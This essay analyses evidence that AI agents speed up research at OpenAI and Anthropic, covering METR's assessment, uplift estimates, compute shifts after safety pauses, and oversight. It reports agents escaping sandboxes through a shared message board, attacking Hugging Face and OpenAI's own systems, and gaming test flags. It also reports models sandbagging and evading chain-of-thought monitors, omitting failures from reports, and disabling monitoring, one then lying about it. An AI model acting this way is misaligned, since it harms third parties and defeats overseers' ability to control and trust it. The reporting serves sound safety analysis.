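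OpenAI remains cautious about what its measurements show, and concluded in November that "humans are still central to AI development" (quoted by Udinmwen). The evidence supports that caution, because although OpenAI's researchers are probably getting more done, neither the experiment counts nor the ECI is evidence that research is several times faster.

### Measurements that would show faster research

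OpenAI could start by following a sample of research ideas from beginning to end. Popular AI suggests asking how many experiments are valid, how many change the next research decision and how many lead to an improvement worth adding to a model. OpenAI could also record how many days each idea took, then compare ideas from 2025 with those from 2026 to see whether they now succeed more often and sooner. Most of the records should already exist, so most of the work would fall to senior researchers, who would have to judge the results without knowing whether agents had helped.

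A more direct measure is how much computing better methods save. Researchers can train small models with January's methods and again with February's, and compare how much computing each set of methods needs to reach the same score. If February's methods need 95 units where January's needed 100, a month of research has reduced the computing needed by 5%.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did something similar. They trained small models with different combinations of public methods and training data from 2019 to 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, an efficiency gain of about 5% a month. A lasting rise from 5% to 10% a month at OpenAI would be strong evidence of faster research.

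Small tests take little compute. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ calculations, which would take about seven hours on a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. But some improvements work only in small models, and a test a million times larger would need about seven million chip-hours, which OpenAI could otherwise use for new research. OpenAI would also have to repeat the tests for reinforcement learning, and if it published the results, competitors would learn how fast its methods are improving.

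Computing saved per month still wouldn't show how much of the progress is due to agents, since a laboratory with more chips can test more ideas. The threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy counts a doubling in pace only if it is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to more computing or other inputs (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

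OpenAI could test whether agents speed up research or only increase activity by taking them away from a random tenth of its research teams for a month. It would leave those teams' computing unchanged and compare how long they and the other teams take to get a reliable result. If agents make researchers 1.9 times as fast, the teams without them would lose almost half their output, and OpenAI would lose about 5% of a month's research. That loss would be substantial but bearable, and OpenAI considers the question important enough to ask for laws about it.

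A month might be too short, however. Teams that have organised their work around agents would struggle at first without them, so the test would overestimate the agents' benefit. The teams would also still be using code that other teams' agents had written, which would make the test underestimate it. OpenAI could reduce the disruption by giving the chosen teams last year's agents instead of none, but it would then learn only how much the newer agents had added.

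## Comparing with what was measured at Anthropic

OpenAI's figures mostly describe what agents do and leave readers to work out whether research goes faster as a result. METR started by measuring how fast Anthropic's models were improving, then asked how much of the change came from AI. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

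### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

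Anthropic also showed METR scores for unreleased models and forecasts of a future model's performance. But METR didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR depended heavily on records that Anthropic supplied.

### The pace on Anthropic's index

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which implies that the earlier one was about 15.

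AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This claim is a little too broad, because METR's estimate covers "well-specified tasks", and progress could be slower on work without clear answers.

The confidence interval also leaves out some of the uncertainty. When METR analysed the scores in other reasonable ways, its estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9. The result can depend heavily on where the faster trend is assumed to begin. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's scores up to April 2026, the growth rate rose 1.86-fold if the faster trend began at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28-fold if it began at Claude Opus 4.6. The second figure was higher because the new trend then depended almost entirely on a jump to one model, Claude Mythos Preview.

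Mythos may have been a larger kind of model than Opus, in which case some of the gain could come from a one-time increase in size. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well, but a jump with no later acceleration doesn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at released models could still argue for a single jump with no change in pace. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

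METR's estimate falls from about two to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, which could exaggerate the later speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the higher estimate to "most" of those who worked on it, so METR's staff weren't unanimous. Some acceleration at Anthropic is very likely, but METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

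### The evidence Anthropic withheld

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. According to Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. So outsiders can debate the index, but they mostly can't check the 80% estimate.

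Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reported that Anthropic had withheld "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers, which is plausible because details of which methods work would be valuable to competitors. METR also wrote that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the argument.

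Outside access can add detail that a company's public reports leave out. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Brinsa reports that METR read a private version of the report, in which the central estimate was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

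The rounding mattered because two is also the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Readers who saw only the public sentence couldn't have known how close the judgment was.

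### What it means for Claude to lead a task

Anthropic also measures automation directly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, covers how much research AI does, how well people oversee it and how the company divides its computing power. By August 2026, Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February.

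"Led" corresponds to level 4 on Epoch AI's automation scale, one level below full autonomy. In the earlier example of filtering a model's training text, Claude would lead if a researcher asked for the comparison and approved the report, and Claude did nearly everything in between. If the researcher split up the work and made the main decisions, Claude would be collaborating.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude model rated its level of automation. More than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or above, and none was rated fully autonomous.

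Turning these ratings into a share of all work requires deciding how much each category counts. If the 378 detailed categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them, and choosing the next training method would count as much as formatting a chart. Weighting by current staff time would avoid that, but a task's weight would shrink as AI took it over, because a task that used to take ten hours may take a person only ten minutes once Claude leads it. Weights fixed at the hours each task took before agents would be better for tracking automation.

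Using Claude as the rater makes it practical to assess hundreds of categories, but two Claude models may make the same mistakes. Both might overrate an agent whose written records describe its work confidently. Anthropic could check this by having researchers rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Consistently generous ratings are unlikely to explain the whole rise from under 1% to 26%, but the level 4 threshold could exaggerate it. If many tasks were just short of level 4 in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all up to it.

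By Amdahl's law, if the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, research would go about 35% faster, not 26%. The actual speed-up could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller because people still have to check what it does.

### From faster models to faster researchers

Cotra argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two.

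The first step separates algorithms from training compute. A model can improve because its developer trains it with more computing power, or because better methods get more out of the same amount. Multiplying the two gives "effective compute", so their growth rates add. Suppose overall progress becomes *m* times as fast while training compute keeps growing at its usual rate. If training compute normally contributes *r* times as much growth as algorithms do, algorithms have to improve *k* times as fast, where

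*k* = *m* + (*m* − 1) × *r*

For a doubling (*m* = 2), *k* is 2.5 if training compute normally contributes half as much as algorithms, and 3 if it contributes the same amount. Cotra also gets about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

In the second step, she works out how much more labour that takes. Finding better algorithms requires researchers to think of ideas and computing power to test them. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

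*k* = *L*^*a* × *C*^(1 − *a*)

Here *L* is the factor by which AI multiplies effective labour, *C* is the ratio of research computing to its old trend, and *a* is the weight of labour. If computing stays on trend (*C* = 1) and labour and computing matter equally (*a* = ½), then *L* = *k*². Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labour.

The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. A laboratory moving at twice the old pace also uses up the easy improvements twice as fast, but its human workforce grows no faster, so AI has to make up the difference. For example, the middle value of *k*, 2.5, requires 6.25 times as much labour. If the harder problems add another 50%, the requirement rises to about 9.4 times. Cotra's own figure is "maybe" 10, which she calls very uncertain.

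Cotra compares a tenfold uplift in this sense to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. That differs from having ten times as many researchers. They would need to coordinate, and some would have to wait for others to finish. For the same reason, OpenAI's 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher can't be used as *L*.

Labour's weight, *a*, matters most in this calculation, because small changes in it have large effects on the answer.

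| Weight of labour (*a*) | Labour needed if algorithms improve 2 times as fast | Labour needed if they improve 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 times | 39 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |

Much of the disagreement among forecasters can be put in these terms. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess that doubling overall progress takes about 5 times as much labour, and puts the figure from the AI Futures Project's model at about 8. Anthropic had suggested a figure closer to 40. If *k* is 2.5, these figures correspond to weights of about 0.57, 0.44 and 0.25. Nobody has measured the weight directly at either company.

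The labour required also depends on the starting estimate of the speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate from METR's report that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, and so brought forward their forecasts for automated research. With equal weights, a speedup of 1.7 times requires 4.2 to 5.8 times as much labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The estimate of 1.4 times from all developers' models requires only 2.6 to 3.2 times as much, even if AI accounts for the whole speedup.

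Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which is close to Cotra's figure of 10 but only weakly supports it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and judged its results to be little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

### If research computing grew too

Cotra's second step also assumes that compute for experiments stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts this. If agents let researchers prepare three times as many experiments, Anthropic has good reason to give them three times as many chips. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle whether experiment compute stayed on trend, because it is a separate input from the compute used to train the final model.

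If research computing grew by the same factor as labour, so that *C* = *L*, the equation would reduce to *L* = *k*, and researchers would need to be only 2 to 3 times as productive instead of 4 to 9. AI would also account for less of the acceleration. Tadepalli gives labour a weight of 0.55, so AI's share would be 55% of the 80% that METR attributed to it, or 44%.

This is a strong objection to the larger uplift figures, but an incentive to buy chips doesn't prove that Anthropic got them. Chips are scarce, and using more for research leaves fewer for customers. It's also debatable whether gains from the extra computing should be excluded from AI's contribution. If Anthropic moved chips to research only because agents had made more experiments worthwhile, AI was still the cause.

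The objection also weakens Davidson's (2026) grounds for ruling out the strongest claims that computing limits research. He argues in *Updates from METR report* that more labour has already roughly doubled the pace without a shortage of computing getting in the way, but he assumes that only labour growth accelerated. If growth in computing also accelerated, Anthropic may have avoided the bottleneck by paying for more chips. Davidson thinks computing could still become a bottleneck later.

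### What this implies about OpenAI

The two companies' evidence differs in who collected it as well as in what it measures.

| | OpenAI's *Research acceleration* posts | Anthropic's automation index | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measured | OpenAI | Anthropic, with Claude investigating and rating tasks | METR, using data from Anthropic |
| What they measured | Agent use, success rates, code, experiments and model capability | Share of research work at each level of automation | Pace of model improvement, and AI's part in it |
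| Who could see the underlying data | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic, and METR within agreed limits |
| What the public didn't get | Individual task records and, it seems, success rates for tasks of several days | The internal messages and documents behind the ratings | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR's result makes it more believable that agents are speeding up research at OpenAI. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models have similar capabilities, and both companies give them to researchers for coding and experiments. If agents can contribute to a large acceleration at Anthropic, there is no obvious reason they would be useless at OpenAI.

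The figure of 1.9 can't be assumed to apply to OpenAI, however. OpenAI may have less spare computing power for experiments, or may have started from a different rate of progress. METR found a figure of 1.4 across all developers, so Anthropic may not be typical. A doubling can also have causes other than agents, as the 2024 speed-up on Epoch AI's public index did.

OpenAI's code figures allow a rougher comparison. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and lines of code changed per contributor at OpenAI also rose about eightfold. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that Anthropic's increase implies that coding agents alone made its researchers more than twice as productive. The same reasoning would apply to OpenAI, but it assumes that each line is as useful and concise as before, which is doubtful for code written by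 agents. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

Cotra's equations show that a twofold uplift at OpenAI could still leave its ECI close to trend. If labour and computing are weighted equally, doubling effective labour makes algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast. Overall progress is then only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, because training compute grows at the same rate as before. The index normally gains 14 points a year, so this would add 3 or 4 points over a year, about the width of the confidence interval for a single model. OpenAI could therefore have kept Pachocki's 2025 promise to accelerate its researchers without a visible change in the ECI's trend.

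A doubling of overall progress, like the one METR estimated at Anthropic, would be much easier to detect, provided the data included unreleased models. The outside evaluators OpenAI has agreed to admit could look for one if the company gave them dated scores for its internal models. To separate the effect of the agents from that of extra chips, they would also need a record of how much computing its experiments used.

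## How safety restrictions changed the research

OpenAI has published one detailed record of how it divides computing power between its models, covering a few unusual weeks in the summer of 2026. In July, its agents attacked another company and then broke into OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI shut down part of its training in response, and in August it restricted work on Astra, its most capable model line. These figures help show how much safety restrictions slow research at a company that wants to automate it.

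### How agents came to attack Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, while the company was training research models it didn't plan to release. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a model's code can reach. OpenAI meant many of them to work without internet access or contact with each other. But they shared an internal service for installing software, and on 12 May an agent that was missing a file left a note there asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used it to reach the internet.

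OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. One of its teams noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled later alerts didn't know how significant the board was. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were misusing the service. The on-call staff saw no need to stop it, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 4 July, the agents' heavy activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents had a new board running the next day.

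The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. An agent passes a task by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with no legitimate way to finish rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat.

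OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. About 700 later attacked Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share models and datasets. They ran code on its servers and obtained some private data.

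The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. They had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, and OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have cheated without attacking anyone. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring software to check. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI put more weight on the agents' wish to find solutions online.

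No human directed the attack, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Many agents joined in after writing that it was outside their assigned task, although others refused. The agents were harder to contain because they persisted and divided up the work, which would also help agents finish a research project lasting several days.

The incident is weaker evidence about the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use every day, because OpenAI had removed some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. When it later ran a similar test with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI designed that comparison after the incident, so it may not predict how agents would behave in a new situation.

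### The break-in at OpenAI

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible.

On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to agents that had gained administrator access to a cluster of its research computers and reached credentials for other internal systems. In a separate test that day, agents running on another internal model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access to the software service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that this second model came from the same family as Astra. OpenAI described it as a distinct model with different later training.

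OpenAI could correctly state that Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, even though a closely related model had helped to compromise OpenAI's own systems. Someone who read only that statement could easily conclude that the problem was confined to an unrelated experimental model.

OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day. It reported no effect on customer data or products. Outsiders know much less about the break-in at OpenAI than about the attack on Hugging Face, because the work by Wijk and colleagues was limited to the attack. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 in credits for using its models. The public account of 19 July is based on OpenAI's own investigation.

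### The shutdown and the two-week pause

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that supplied sandboxes for training. This mattered most for reinforcement learning (RL), which depends on scoring a model's attempts at tasks. A model learning to fix a program, for example, has to run the program to test its fix. Without a sandbox it can't do this, so there is no score to learn from. Pretraining uses existing text, so it doesn't need to run code.

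OpenAI restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly. It then reviewed each kind of research in turn to decide which could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed more changes first.

OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pause as time to strengthen the research systems and extend monitoring. The research model behind most of the attack wasn't intended for release, so OpenAI dealt with it separately. It stopped training and using the model and locked away its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

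| Date | What OpenAI stopped | What resumed or continued |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | The service that supplied sandboxes for training | A restricted version of the service, with each kind of work needing clearance |
| Late July, for two weeks | RL on its latest models intended for release | Smaller-scale training and evaluations, while the largest planned RL run stayed on hold |
| By 25 July | Training and use of the research model behind most of the attack | Nothing automatically, since each use would need separate approval |
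| 7 August | Work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules | Work that met the rules, with safety and alignment research first in line to move to more secure systems |

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. But other research, product work and some of the training continued during the pause.

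OpenAI later cited the pause as proof that it would slow down when safety required it. The initial shutdown is poor evidence of that, because agents had just taken control of part of the research infrastructure, and any company would have had to close and repair the affected systems, whatever it thought about the long-term risks of AI. OpenAI's decision to delay its largest planned RL run is better evidence. The run was still on hold on 26 August, more than five weeks after the shutdown, while the company gathered more evidence that its models were aligned.

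OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Monitoring also requires ongoing computing, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the inference computing that it monitors. With that overhead, the same chips could do only about 83% as much of the monitored work. The overhead varies widely and applies only to the parts of training and testing that OpenAI monitors.

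OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. Training had resumed by 24 October, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### The August limits on Astra

The August restrictions had a different cause. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tests models for dangerous capabilities and sets two thresholds, High and Critical, with safeguards for each. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra.

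A model can reach the Critical threshold in two ways. It could find previously unknown weaknesses in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Or it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. "Cannot rule out" is a lower standard than proof that Astra could do either. That standard makes sense for a safety policy because waiting for proof could leave a dangerous model in a weakly protected environment.

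OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security rules. It also began monitoring all use of Astra that involved tools, not only RL training and evaluations. On 18 August, many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the limits. Kahn reported that it was the first model the company had rated Critical for cybersecurity. The limits might have delayed the release, but there is no public schedule to compare it with.

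### Where the computing power went

OpenAI reported in its September post that, in the week after 7 August, the number of GPUs allocated to RL for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the number allocated to RL for other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall.

These three percentages are enough to work out how OpenAI had divided its RL computing beforehand. Let *A* be the allocation to Astra-class models before the new limits and *B* the allocation to all other models. The rise in *B* was 85% of the fall in *A*, so

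0.172 × *B* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*

which gives *B* ≈ 2.9 × *A*. Other models were already using about 2.9 times as much computing as Astra. That is why a modest percentage rise in their share could absorb most of a large percentage fall in Astra's.

The table sets the total before 7 August at 100 units.

| | Before the new limits | The following week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
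| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

The total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI rounded the 85%, but this hardly affects the result. The fall would be 3.2% with an offset of 80%, and 1.4% with an offset of 90%.

The 2% measures only the effect of the August limits, because the shutdown in July had already caused a sharp decline in RL computing. If Astra's allocation had halved in July, a further fall of 59.2% would leave it at about a fifth of its original level. The total could likewise have been far below normal in early August and then barely changed for a week.

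The July shutdown also makes it harder to tell why computing use for other models rose, because teams were still recovering from it. OpenAI considers the pattern consistent with researchers switching from Astra to other models, and it has heard from researchers who found new uses for the chips. But if work on other models would have grown by 10% that week anyway, only the remaining 7.2 percentage points would be a response to the Astra limits. Switching would then have made up for about 36% of Astra's fall instead of 85%, and total computing use would have been about 9% lower than without the limits.

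Some of the work that Astra lost was probably safety work rather than research aimed at making it more capable. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing for Astra-class RL experiments went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements. If that was still true just before the new limits, stopping all other work would have cut Astra's allocation by less than 50%, so at least nine percentage points of the 59.2% fall must have come from the safety tests. Some of these tests may have finished rather than been stopped.

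### What the shift means for pauses

OpenAI concludes that when a company restricts one use of computing power, the chips "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". It therefore wants discussions about the pace of AI to cover what happens to restricted computing as well as what to restrict. The Next Web agrees that computing can be redirected but points out that the figures also measure "what a safety restriction achieves inside one company that wanted it to work". If most of the computing moves to other uses even in that company, one that opposed a restriction could presumably find more ways around it.

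Whether the August limits worked depends on what they were for. OpenAI wanted to keep a model with possibly critical hacking abilities out of environments that weren't secure enough. Moving the chips to other work doesn't matter much for that purpose, provided the other work was safer. A restriction meant to slow AI research overall should reduce total chip use, and a 2% fall would barely count.

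Moving an experiment from Astra to a model in the class of GPT-5.6 Sol didn't necessarily make it safe, because the new model could be one that had already escaped its limits. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was comparable in scale to Sol, and agents running on Sol itself took part. OpenAI partly addressed this by requiring monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, so researchers can't avoid monitoring by switching between those models.

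Research on less capable models can also help the restricted one. A team might develop a better way to score coding tasks on a smaller model, then apply it to Astra once the limits allow. The restriction would then delay the final training run but not the work on the scoring method.

If OpenAI could protect its most dangerous model and lose only 2% of its RL computing, it would have little excuse for not doing so, and competitors would have less reason to resist similar rules. But the 2% measures the amount of computing lost, not the value of the work. Before the limits, researchers had chosen to use the chips that later moved to other work for Astra, so they presumably valued the alternatives less. If an hour of computing on the alternatives was worth half as much to them, the 12.8 units that moved would replace only 6.4 units of Astra computing. The loss would then be equivalent to about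 8.7 units of Astra computing, nearly four times the fall in the total.

A single week is also too short to show how a long restriction would affect research. Researchers may have had useful experiments on other models ready to run, but they could run out of them after three months. Or they might reorganise their work around the other models, so that the restriction affects them less over time.

The July shutdown removed a service that many kinds of RL depended on, so researchers couldn't get around the shutdown just by switching models. Its broader reach is probably why RL computing fell sharply in July but hardly changed in August. Some of the chips freed in July may have gone to pretraining or other work outside OpenAI's figures.

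Other measures of research activity were high during the restrictions. The number of experiments reached a record in August, and agents' running time grew rapidly. OpenAI's researchers and their agents evidently still had plenty of work despite the limits on Astra's training.

To make a future pause slow research on more capable models, OpenAI would have to limit the total computing for that research or decide in advance where the freed chips will go. For example, it could have reserved the 12.8 units for alignment and security work. Total computing would still have fallen by about 2%, but an eighth of the company's RL computing would have gone to safety work.

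## Judging whether oversight is keeping up

OpenAI's researchers can't review everything their agents do. In OpenAI's November figures, agents ran for an average of 45.6 hours per researcher per day. A researcher who spent two hours a day checking that work would have less than three minutes for each hour the agents ran.

Monitors, which are AI models that check the agents' work, therefore do most of the supervising. When a monitor finds something serious, it alerts a person who can stop the job. People mostly see only what the monitors pass on, so their control over the agents depends on how well the monitors work.

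At this scale, even an accurate monitor produces many false alarms. Suppose it checks 54,000 tasks, 54 of which involve serious misbehaviour. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless tasks, staff get about 49 real alarms and 539 false ones. With only one real alarm in twelve, staff who get used to dismissing false alarms may well dismiss a real one. Oversight also depends on what staff do after they investigate an alert. OpenAI's on-call staff looked into one before the Hugging Face attack and let the test continue.

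### How chain-of-thought monitoring works

OpenAI relies most heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor reads the reasoning a model writes out. How well this works depends on how OpenAI trains the model. Suppose a model writes, "I can't fix this program, so I'll change the test." If training penalised that sentence, the model might learn to leave it out and change the test anyway. OpenAI tries to score only the results, not the reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide what it is doing.

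Pachocki writes that when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it hid the model's reasoning from users mainly so that nobody would later press the company to make the reasoning more presentable. A secondary reason was to keep competitors from training their own models on it.

He considers checks like this arguably more important than the methods that make a model behave well, because nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will apply its training to new situations. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke into computers unrelated to their task, and nobody could have predicted from their training which rules they would keep.

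In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki warns that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing", partly because agents now reason while exchanging messages with people, software and other agents. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages in training, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning and at solving hard problems without written reasoning.

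Pachocki hopes to make the model's reasoning easier to monitor again and to also monitor the activity inside its network, but he describes this as work in progress. Until then, he expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck for AI progress in general, which fits his view that no laboratory can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. If OpenAI acts on that view, weaker monitoring should slow its research.

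### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the decline in more detail. Astra controls its written reasoning better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, the model could do so undetected. It also sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

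OpenAI says these results come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. It takes this to mean that Astra can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

The evidence about Astra's behaviour is more encouraging. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, monitors flagged Astra for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. But Astra's misbehaviour could also have been harder to detect. If both models misbehaved on 100 tasks, and the monitors caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's, the flags would halve without any improvement in behaviour. OpenAI's monitors also look at what agents do, so detection probably didn't fall by half. Astra probably did behave better, though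 the number of flags can't show by how much.

Astra is also harder to contain. OpenAI tested whether models could break 22 pieces of software of the kinds it uses internally, including programs that run an agent's code or filter its internet traffic. Astra, the newer model, broke ten, and Sol broke one. OpenAI says it has further layers of protection behind this software, but the test suggests that the first layer is much weaker against Astra than against Sol.

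OpenAI has responded mainly by monitoring more of the agents' work. It extended its internal monitoring in August and runs a similar monitor on most customer use of Astra with tools. OpenAI acknowledges that an agent may do harm before this second monitor intervenes, because the monitor doesn't delay the agent's actions while checking them. OpenAI also requires each new version of Astra to pass alignment tests before staff can use it, and restricts their access at first.

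The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to the system card highlights that Mowshowitz goes through, the model is better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It also shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. This matters a great deal for a research intern because such omissions hide failures from the researcher who has to catch them. In the earlier example about filtering training text, the agent might notice that the marking of the mathematics test had changed, rank the variants anyway and never mention the change.

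Mowshowitz thinks chain-of-thought monitoring already has little value where it matters, or soon will, and that OpenAI doesn't seem to have a plan to fix this. The claim about OpenAI's plans is a little too harsh, since Pachocki names approaches that OpenAI is pursuing. Mowshowitz also accepts that, for now, monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. But two releases in a row have made the reasoning less reliable as evidence, and wider monitoring doesn't solve that.

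### Agents that weakened the monitoring

On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied what it had done. ABC News reported both cases in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent keeps working on its task when it should stop and ask. For example, an agent told to get a stalled job running might switch off a monitor that seemed to be in the way. But OpenAI also said it had no satisfying explanation. Over-persistence explains the interference better than it explains the false denial, although models sometimes give wrong accounts of their own work without any apparent purpose.

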